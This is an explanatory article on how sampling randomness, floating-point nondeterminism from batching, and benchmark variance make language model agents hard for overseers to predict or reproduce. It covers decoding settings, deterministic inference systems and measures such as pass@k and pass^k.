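# Sampling randomness and the predictability of language model agents to overseers

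## How chance enters what a language model agent does

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A language model agent connects such a model to tools. The model writes an instruction, such as a web search or a command, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. This repeats until the task ends. A run is one complete attempt at a task, including all its text, tool calls and tool results. Most agents pick each piece of text by a weighted random draw, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ. An overseer, meaning any person, institution or system that has to judge, predict or check what an agent does, therefore cannot assume that the next run will resemble the last.

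### From scores to a token

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. A model's vocabulary, its fixed list of tokens, has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary. The model uses all the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier token, but logits are not probabilities, since they can be negative and need not add up to one. The softmax formula converts them to probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

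Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

The temperature is a number that divides every logit before this step. With temperature T and logits z, the full formula is:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. The order of the tokens stays the same. For the three tokens above, rounded to whole percentages:

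| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a special case because the formula would divide by zero at temperature 0. Software instead takes the token with the highest logit every time, which is called greedy decoding.

A second setting, top-p, cuts off the unlikely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed keeping the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescaling those probabilities. They wanted a shortlist that, unlike one of fixed length, grows when many tokens are plausible and shrinks when only a few are. With p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens in the example reach 91%, so top-p drops the third and rescales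 the other two to 73% and 27%. The cut matters to an overseer interested in rare behaviour because a token outside the set has a probability of exactly zero at that point, whereas temperature alone would have left it a small one.

Ordinary sampling settings leave much to chance. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two coding models at their vendors' recommended settings, with temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. At a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, the first token in the example would be chosen about 81% of the time, the second 19%, and the third never.

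The draw itself needs a random number, and ordinary computers have no truly random ones to offer, as *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out. They use a pseudorandom generator instead, an algorithm whose output looks random although each number follows from the generator's internal state. One can picture the three probabilities laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1. The first token occupies the stretch up to 0.67, the second the stretch from there to 0.91, and the third the remainder. If the generator returns 0.70, the second token is the result. (Much serving software uses a different method with the same probabilities, the Gumbel-max trick.)

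The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it determines every draw that follows. Hydari and Iqbal supply a short script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, and gives both the same seed. Sampling is on, but the two copies should still write identical text on an ordinary processor with matching software.

Outsiders have little access to these controls on the leading commercial models. OpenAI added a seed setting to its programming interface in November 2023, but its current reference page, *Create chat completion*, marks the setting as deprecated and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the option to view token probabilities from any request that uses reasoning, and developers cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos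 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature and top-p, and Moonshot AI does not let users of its programming interface change either setting on Kimi K2.6. An outside overseer of GPT-6 Astra can't set the randomness or read the probabilities, and has to estimate the probabilities by running the model many times and counting the results.

### From one draw to a whole run

Each sampled token joins the text and changes the logits for the next. In an agent, the finished text then becomes an action, and the result of that action becomes part of the text for the next round. Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer support agent, simplified so that each action is a single token. With their invented logits and a temperature of 1, the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the customer's order, a 20% chance of escalating the case, a 14% chance of asking a clarifying question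 and a 2% chance of denying the request. A less likely token might only change the wording of a chatbot's answer, but here it changes how the agent handles the request and what it reads afterwards.

A run contains many such draws. In *Interlock* (2026), a study of long tasks for tool-using agents, the average run took about 28 turns and 42 tool calls. The 8,957 runs its researchers selected for training contained about 154 million tokens written by the model, an average of roughly 17,000 draws per run.

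Even small chances of departing from the most likely choice add up over that many draws. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, and the most likely action at each step has a 99% chance. The chance that it takes the most likely action every time is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the odds stay the same after a departure, runs depart twice on average. The run with no departures is far more common than any other single run, since a particular run with one departure has a chance of at most 0.14%, but there are so many other runs that their combined chance is about 87%.

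Small changes in the probability at each step greatly change how often the most likely run happens. At 99.9% per step, it happens 82% of the time, and at 95%, about once in 28,500 attempts. The same arithmetic applies to tokens. For one exact text of 17,000 tokens to appear in half of all runs, each token would need an average probability of about 99.996%.

These sums include every departure, even those that make no difference. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent calls from the arguments it gives them, and hypothesizes that the sequence is much more stable. Two runs might search for slightly different phrases but otherwise follow the same procedure. Other departures change the outcome. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on workplace web applications, one model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. The paper attributes such swings to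 small sampling differences at decision points, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. This explanation is plausible, but a difference in scores alone doesn't show where two runs diverged.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which draws on 60,000 runs on a set of software repair tasks, found that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and that these small differences grow into different strategies. Runs can also diverge on short tasks. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions ten times each at temperature 0.7, using three simple tools. The runs averaged only four to five steps, but ten runs on the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions on average, depending on the model.

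### Three sources of variation

Sampling is only one reason why runs differ. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes randomness that designers introduce on purpose from randomness that arises in the implementation and persists at temperature 0. The deliberate kind is sampling randomness, and the other is numerical nondeterminism. Computers round intermediate results, so doing the same sums in a different order can shift the logits very slightly, and this can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied.

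OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes sending one request five times with the seed set to 123 and the temperature set to 0. The five responses included four different texts, although the identifier for the server configuration was the same each time. The texts were more similar to one another than those from five requests at the default temperature without a seed.

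The third source is a changing environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls an environment nondeterministic if the same action in the same state can lead to different results, and gives the example of the live web, with its constant updates and pop-up windows. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) adds personalised pages, limits on how often a program may send requests, and A/B tests, in which a site shows different versions to different visitors. Response times can also vary. If a tool that usually answers in two seconds takes a minute, the agent's software may give up and try something else.

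Each source needs its own remedy. A fixed seed controls only sampling randomness; as Hydari and Iqbal note, it cannot keep a web page unchanged or prevent a tool from timing out. Keeping the environment fixed requires recording tool results and playing them back, or giving the agent a frozen copy of the site or database. Only someone who controls the machines and software that run the model can remove numerical nondeterminism, and an ordinary customer does not control them. Once any of the three sources has changed one token or tool result, all the later text may differ, and an overseer who compares only the final answers cannot tell which source was responsible.

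### Predicting the distribution and predicting the draw

When an agent's behaviour depends partly on chance, predicting it can mean predicting the distribution of behaviour or a single draw. The distribution is how often the agent would do each possible thing in a given situation over many runs. A single draw is what it does on one particular occasion. With a fair die, for example, we know that each face has a one in six chance of coming up, but not which face will come up next.

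The same holds for the three-token example. A forecaster who knows that the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% knows the whole distribution, but the best guess for the next draw, the first token, will still be wrong a third of the time. Further study of the model would not improve that guess. One run is enough to check a prediction of a single draw, but testing a forecast of 9% takes many runs.

How well an agent's output distribution predicts its next action depends on the agent and the situation. If an agent would refuse a certain request 999 times in 1,000, a forecaster who knows this can predict its next answer almost perfectly, but if it would refuse half the time, even a forecaster who knows the exact distribution can only guess. Prediction also gets harder as tasks get longer. An agent that is 99% predictable at every step is unlikely to follow any one path that a forecaster could name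 over 200 steps.

Unlike a die roll, a pseudorandom draw can be predicted by anyone who has the seed and can repeat the exact computation. In *DiFR*, a method for checking that a company runs a model as advertised, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had a provider and a verifier share a seed, and more than 98% of their tokens matched. Numerical noise accounts for the rest. The verifier computes each token from the provider's actual text up to that point, so one mismatch does not affect later comparisons, whereas a second copy generating its own text could diverge after the first mismatch. Rerunning an agent with a known seed shows which action it takes under that seed, but almost nothing about how often it would take the same action under other seeds.

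The vocabulary in this field is not settled. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), for instance, uses "consistency" for behaving the same way under identical conditions and "predictability" for whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. An agent could do well on predictability in this sense even if an outsider could not predict what it would do next.

The kind of prediction an overseer needs depends on the job. Evaluators, who measure what a model can do and how often it misbehaves, need the distribution, which a single run per task estimates poorly. An auditor who suspects that a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model can also compare distributions, but Karvonen and colleagues argue that checking individual draws against a shared seed leaves the provider far less room to cheat. Incident investigators want to reconstruct a single draw that has already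 happened. Hydari and Iqbal consider this feasible, at least approximately, if the operator logged the original context, the tool results and the decoding settings. To predict whether the accident will happen again, investigators also need the distribution.

Other agents may also want to predict what a language model agent will do. An agent that deals with it a thousand times can often plan around how often it takes each action, but one deciding whether to trust it with a single irreversible payment would much rather know which action it will sample that time.

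## Why temperature 0 and a fixed seed do not guarantee the same output

People who want a model to give the same output every time usually set its temperature to 0, fix its seed, or do both. On most servers this is not enough, because the logits can differ slightly between two identical requests. Engineers understand why this happens and can prevent it on machines they control, though this makes the model somewhat slower. Customers of the leading commercial models cannot prevent it, and on many of those models they can no longer set the temperature or the seed.

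### Greedy, deterministic and reproducible

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but it does not change how the computer calculates the logits. Determinism means that the same input always produces the same output. For an outside checker, reproducibility means being able to get the same output on different hardware.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. In OpenAI's 2023 test, greedy decoding was not deterministic, since five identical requests at temperature 0 produced four different texts. Sampling at temperature 0.6 is not greedy, but it gives the same token every time if the logits and the seed stay exactly the same. A system that always repeats its output on one machine may also produce different output on another. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that responses could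 change with the number and version of the GPUs, the graphics chips that run most language models. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can redirect all the reasoning after it.

### From a rounding error to a different text

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1000 plus 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000. The next two additions go the same way, and the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010. (The exact answer is 1012.)

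The order of addition also matters on real chips, which work in binary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all tiny. A model computes its logits from many long sums, so changing the order of addition can change the logits slightly.

When a language model turns a text into logits, the order of addition does not normally depend on which GPU core finishes first. Finishing order is a common explanation for why two identical requests add numbers in different orders, because a GPU's many cores work at the same time and some GPU operations add each core's part to a running total as soon as it is ready. Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reject this explanation for language models. They point out that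 a GPU can multiply the same two large matrices 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time, although it uses floating-point numbers and many cores. In a language model, there are usually enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones, and when several cores share a sum, the software can combine their parts in a set order.

Thinking Machines Lab traces the problem to batching instead. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, which makes much better use of the chip. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, divide up their sums differently at different batch sizes to keep all the cores busy.

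*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel has one core add the first pair and another add the second, then adds the two results. If the batch has four rows, each core can take whole rows and add each one from left to right. For a row of 1000, 4, 4 and 4, with each sum rounded to three significant digits, the total would be 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one.

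*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the values in other users' requests never enter the calculation, and that only the way the server groups the work affects the order of addition. Whether the server processes a long prompt in one go or in several pieces can also change the order. Other kinds of chip have the same problem.

An operator who replayed every request in exactly the same batches would therefore get the same outputs again. A user who resends a request may get a different output, because they control only that request and cannot see the others in the batch.

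A slightly different logit usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the most likely token has a clear lead over the rest. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other one. Every later token is then computed from different input, so later differences can be far larger than a rounding error.

A fixed seed does not prevent any of this. In the three-token example, random numbers up to about 0.67 select the first token and slightly larger ones select the second. A change in the logits moves that boundary slightly, so a random number between the old and new boundaries selects a different token. Batching can also change the random numbers. If the software assigns them by position in the batch, a request that moves to another position receives a different number. Deterministic systems avoid this by tying the random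 numbers to the request, so that other requests do not affect which numbers it receives.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the overall effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The lab sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, until the model gave Feynman's place of birth. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the 992 that said Queens must have later diverged into at least 72 versions.

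The lab then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the differences. The figure of 80 is less informative because it comes from one prompt, one model and one pattern of traffic.

Gond and colleagues compared outputs over a wider set of prompts. They ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, first one at a time and then in changing batches, generating 512 tokens per output. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some outputs matched throughout. After the first mismatch, most pairs of outputs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

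An agent is therefore unlikely to repeat a run exactly. No version of the Feynman text made up more than 7.8% of the total, so two texts picked at random had at most about an 8% chance of matching. Those texts were 1,000 tokens long, while the agent runs in *Interlock* averaged roughly 17,000 tokens and also depended on what the tools returned.

### What determinism costs

The simplest remedy is to process one request at a time, which keeps the batch size constant but makes the server lose most of its speed. This may still be fast enough for an evaluator with a few hundred prompts and a private copy of a model, but a company with many users needs something faster.

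Batch-invariant kernels allow batching but fix the order of addition by dividing every sum the same way at every batch size, even when another division would be faster. In attention, where the model relates each new token to the earlier text, an ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier positions into four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version uses parts of 256, with a last part of 232, however many cores are free.

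The first version was slow, though Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise the new kernels. In the lab's test, a server with one GPU ran an eight-billion-parameter model to produce 1,000 short texts. This ordinarily took 26 seconds, but took 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode built on this work for SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers. vLLM, another widely used program for this, adopted the same approach.

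Later measurements still showed a large slowdown. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large jobs. The slowdown was greater when only some requests needed deterministic answers, because everything in a batch has to go through the same kernels. With eleven requests in progress, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second in its ordinary mode. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, their combined rate fell to 415.

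Their own system, LLM-42, limits most of the overhead of determinism to the requests that need it. It borrows from speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and a slower one checks them. LLM-42 first generates tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batches the traffic produces. It then runs a block of those tokens through the same model again. The block always has the same size, so the order of addition is always the same. Tokens that match the second pass go to the user. At the first mismatch, the system takes the token from the second pass, discards the rest of the block and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the second pass, since small differences in them could affect later tokens.

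The second pass takes much less time per token than the first because the model can process existing tokens in parallel but must generate new ones one at a time. Mismatches are also uncommon, and more than half of the requests in one test needed no correction. When one request in eleven was deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% below the ordinary rate. In a simulated live service with 12 requests arriving per second, the median answer took 2.15 seconds in SGLang's ordinary mode, 4.64 seconds in its deterministic mode, and 2.21 seconds with LLM-42 when 2% of requests were deterministic.

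The prototype can't reuse stored calculations from earlier turns of a conversation. This is a drawback for agents, which usually send their whole history back to the model at every turn. In a run of 28 turns, the server would have to reprocess the early text each time. Gond and colleagues' speed tests also used only one small model, and in the large jobs the outputs averaged between about 190 and 512 tokens.

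CORUN, which Zhao and colleagues at Nanjing University, Tencent and Peking University published in August 2026, keeps the batch size constant instead. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CORUN therefore processes each new prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of a fixed size (256 in the main tests), adding padding when there are too few requests to fill a batch. This lets it use the fast kernels almost everywhere.

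Zhao and colleagues tested three large models on several kinds of work and found that CORUN generated 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In one example with 32 requests, one decoding step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CORUN. The gains shrink when the server has few requests, because most of each batch is then padding. With one request in progress, CORUN was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the fixed batch size exceeded 64.

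CORUN suits an evaluator who needs deterministic outputs for thousands of test prompts on an open-weight model, because that workload can keep its batches full. LLM-42 is better for a company that serves ordinary customers and occasionally has to give an auditor a repeatable answer. It also handles fluctuating traffic, and Zhao and colleagues themselves recommend it for those conditions.

The papers disagree about how fast LLM-42 is when every request has to be deterministic. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their tests, and 6% slower in that one. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CORUN and batch-invariant kernels. In their tests it also discarded 45% of its draft tokens on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, compared with 24% on an ordinary model of similar size. They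 suggest that a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork. Both teams were testing their own system against a rival, and they used different models and settings, so a provider would have to measure the slowdown on its own models.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether CORUN is deterministic by running 32 prompts on each of the three models, first one at a time and then in a batch of 32, at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed. All the outputs matched, and so did the probability of each chosen token. But the outputs were at most eight tokens long, and differences often appear only after hundreds of tokens. The argument that CORUN is deterministic for longer outputs relies mainly on a mathematical proof, which assumes that the kernels behave as described.

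Even this guarantee holds only if the prompt, seed, model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs all stay the same. A different chip or a new version of a kernel can change the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues mention other kernels that give the same result when the number of GPUs sharing a model changes, but these don't solve the general problem of reproducing a text on someone else's equipment. An outside checker whose chips differ from the provider's will usually have to tolerate small numerical mismatches.

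### What outsiders can set on hosted models

Customers who access a model through a company's API can use these methods only if the company offers them. Otherwise, they have only the settings in the API, and there are now fewer of those.

When OpenAI introduced its seed setting in November 2023, it also began returning a "system fingerprint" with each response. This code identifies the server's configuration, so developers could use it to see whether OpenAI had changed something that might affect the output. The texts in OpenAI's test differed even though they shared a fingerprint. Batching would explain this, because the number of requests on a server can change from second to second while its configuration stays the same. OpenAI has since deprecated the seed setting, which means that the company discourages its use and may remove it. Its guidance for GPT-6 also rules out temperature and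 top-p on requests that use reasoning.

Anthropic's API used to accept a temperature between 0 and 1. In a 2025 version of its reference page, Anthropic warned that even at 0.0 the results "will not be fully deterministic". Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it withdrew the temperature setting, along with top-p and top-k, which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 reject any request that sets one of the three to a non-default value. In August 2026, Anthropic also removed the three settings from the main request methods of its Python SDK.

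The restriction also applies to newer models. According to the release notes, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can reject requests with these settings. Claude Fable 5.1 can reject non-default temperature and top-p values, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many companies' models. Anthropic's migration guide for Fable 5.2 advises developers to leave both out. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a different setting, effort, which controls how much the model thinks, how long it takes and what it costs. More effort may produce a better answer, but it does not make the answer repeatable. Some older models remain adjustable. A November 2026 release note refers to requests that set a non-default temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

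Researchers who use a model through an intermediary may not notice that it no longer accepts a temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. A researcher could request temperature 0, receive normal answers and report the results as greedy decoding when the model had been sampling. Readers of an evaluation of a recent hosted model should check whether the stated temperature had any effect.

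Some companies still offer a seed. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, tells customers that consecutive requests with the same seed return the same tokens, though model updates may break this. In its example, a model asked twice for a random word answers "onomatopoeia" both times. This is weak evidence about long outputs, because rounding errors have little chance to change an answer of a few tokens. Customers can test the claim by sending the same long request a few hundred times at different hours.

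### A slightly different prompt

Determinism guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input. Adding a comma or rewording a sentence changes the tokens the model receives, which can shift the logits much more than rounding does, so the answer may change.

Outside tests, agents rarely receive exactly the same input twice, because their prompts often contain the date, a list of files or the results of a web search. An overseer who runs a deterministic agent 1,000 times on one fixed prompt will get the same output every time, and will learn no more about how it responds to similar prompts than from a single run.

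Greedy decoding can exaggerate the effect of a small change. Suppose an agent is choosing between two actions, each a single token, with logits of 2.00 for approving a refund and 1.99 for refusing it. At temperature 0, it approves every time. If an extra comma in the customer's message raises the refusal logit to 2.01, it refuses every time. At temperature 1, the same comma would only lower the chance of approval from 50.25% to 49.75%.

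## How much an agent's results vary between identical runs

An evaluation is reproducible if someone who repeats it reaches the same conclusion, even if the transcripts differ. For example, two labs might test the same pair of agents and both find that agent A solves more tasks than agent B. But if the gap between the agents' scores is small compared with the variation between identical runs, the second lab may well find that B solves more.

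*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, ran ten locally hosted model setups five times each. Across 28 tasks, 82.5% of the pass-or-fail results stayed the same in all five runs. The models did better through a structured interface than in the software's own syntax, by more than the variation between runs could explain. However, the paper does not treat the data as reliable enough to rank models that are only one or two passes apart.

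### Variation from runs and variation from tasks

Chance affects a benchmark score in two ways. The agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. The benchmark's makers also picked certain tasks out of many that would have served as well, and another selection might have suited the agent better or worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two effects. For n tasks with K runs of each:

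variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely results spread around their average. The variance between tasks reflects how much the agent's long-run success rate differs across tasks. The variance between runs is the spread in results when the agent repeats the same task. If the agent passes a task with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when it passes half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails. Running each task more times reduces only the effect of variance between runs on the average score, while adding tasks reduces the effect of both.

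Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes a case in which extra runs are useless. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers on every run, so one always gets 50 right and the other 52. With a different 100 questions, either score could easily change by 5, so the 2-point lead is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

Results vary more between identical runs on small benchmarks. If an agent's results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation between repeats of a pass-or-fail benchmark can reach 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 2.2 points with 500. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of Arabic-centred models, reports three runs per benchmark. The least stable benchmarks tended to be small, including one with 100 questions, while several large ones had an average standard deviation of 0.2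 points or less.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and agents attempt each at least five times. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, found that 24 of 25 gaps between agents with neighbouring ranks were essentially noise when it treated the tasks as a sample. The broad order is more stable, as Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* when they released a corrected version of the benchmark after finding defects in 28 tasks. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points on the corrected version, but their order barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means exactly the same order).

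Some differences between labs remain even when each lab averages its results over many runs. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the machines with the most and the least resources. A lab that repeated the test only on its own machines would not detect this difference. Terminal-Bench's developers have since calibrated the time, processing power and memory for each task in version 4.0.

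### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measures the variation between runs on a much larger scale. For the paper, researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm ran three open-weight models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, with automatic tests to check each repair. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model.

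The researchers tested each model in two scaffolds, which are programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results. They wrote one, nano-agent, to be as simple as possible, while the other, R2E-Gym, has more features. They ran each pairing of model and scaffold at temperature 0 and at the model's recommended temperature, which was 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2. Repeating 500 tasks ten times in each of these 12 configurations gave 60,000 runs.

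The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved, followed by the standard deviation between the ten repeats:

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
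| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten scores for each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature 0.6, for example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. A lab that ran it once could have published either figure. A gain of 2 or 3 points reported from single runs may therefore be luck. Single runs can still reveal much larger differences. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, and any single run would have shown this.

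Temperature 0 (greedy decoding) did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation was at least as high as at the recommended temperature in all six configurations, and it exceeded 1.5 points in three of them. Ten repeats are too few to show that temperature 0 makes scores noisier, but they are enough to show that it doesn't make them stable.

Lowering the temperature to 0 only delayed divergence between runs. Half of the pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs in nano-agent had diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1 and by the 56th at temperature 0, when nearly all of the run was still to come.

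In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a tool for building websites, steps through pages of results. The model wrote the same first 93 tokens in both runs, then planned to search for the relevant class in one and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Opposite results can follow a small difference in wording, though one pair of runs is not enough to prove that the wording caused the failure.

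These models are much weaker than today's. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports a score of 95.0% on the same benchmark, averaged over five trials. At that level, the standard deviation between repeated runs can hardly exceed 1 percentage point, because the model fails so few tasks.

Strong models can also be very consistent on individual tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. It fully solved 42 tasks in every run, two in four of the five runs, and six in none. The standard deviation of its score across runs was 1.8 points, entirely because it failed those two tasks in the first run.

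An agent's average score can also stay steady while its results on individual cases vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on a coding test with 32 cases. The standard deviation was only 0.94 on a 100-point quality index, because gains on some cases offset losses on others, but 16 of the 32 cases passed in some runs and failed in others. GLM-5.1 had a smaller standard deviation than Astra, even though half of its cases changed, compared with two of Astra's 50 tasks. The two tests use different scores, so the standard deviations are not strictly comparable. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent will handle a particular task needs the results for that task.

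### pass@k and pass^k

Two common measures show what happens when an agent attempts a task k times. pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent solves a task 70% of the time, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs (pass@5) and a 17% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). The same agent can look almost perfect or quite unreliable, depending on which figure its developer publishes.

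pass@k makes sense if something can pick out a successful attempt, as good software tests can. *τ-bench* (2024), a test based on simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work that an agent has to get right every time. Some benchmarks now report both. In July 2026, Ehrenberg (2026) announced that Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, would run each model three times and measure pass@3 and pass^3.

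Evaluators do not know p, so they estimate both measures from recorded runs. If an agent attempts a task m times and succeeds c times:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(m, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas give the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). If an agent solves a task in seven of ten runs, there are 252 possible groups of five. All of them contain a success, since only three runs failed, and 21 contain only successes. The estimates are therefore 100% for pass@5 and 8.3% for pass^5, while the true values are 99.8% and 17% if p is really 70%. Such errors can be large for one task but tend to cancel out over hundreds of tasks.

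At temperature 1 in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. So in five attempts at each task, it would solve about 16 of every 100 tasks every time, 37 some of the time, and 47 not at all. More than half of its score in a typical run came from tasks it could not solve reliably.

The 34.4% alone isn't enough to work this out. An agent with a 34.4% chance on every task would have a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%, while one that always solved the same 34.4% of tasks would score 34.4% on both. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with 63.5% for pass@1, 76.2% for pass@5 and 49.1% for pass^5. On the desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.2%, 88.0% and 84% on the same three measures, so retrying would gain almost nothing.

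*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses another measure, outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. A task with a 70% success rate contributes only 0.16. The researchers ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task, at temperature 0 where that setting was available. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. These findings don't contradict the results for Astra, a newer model tested on different tasks.

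### Temperature changes the score as well as the noise

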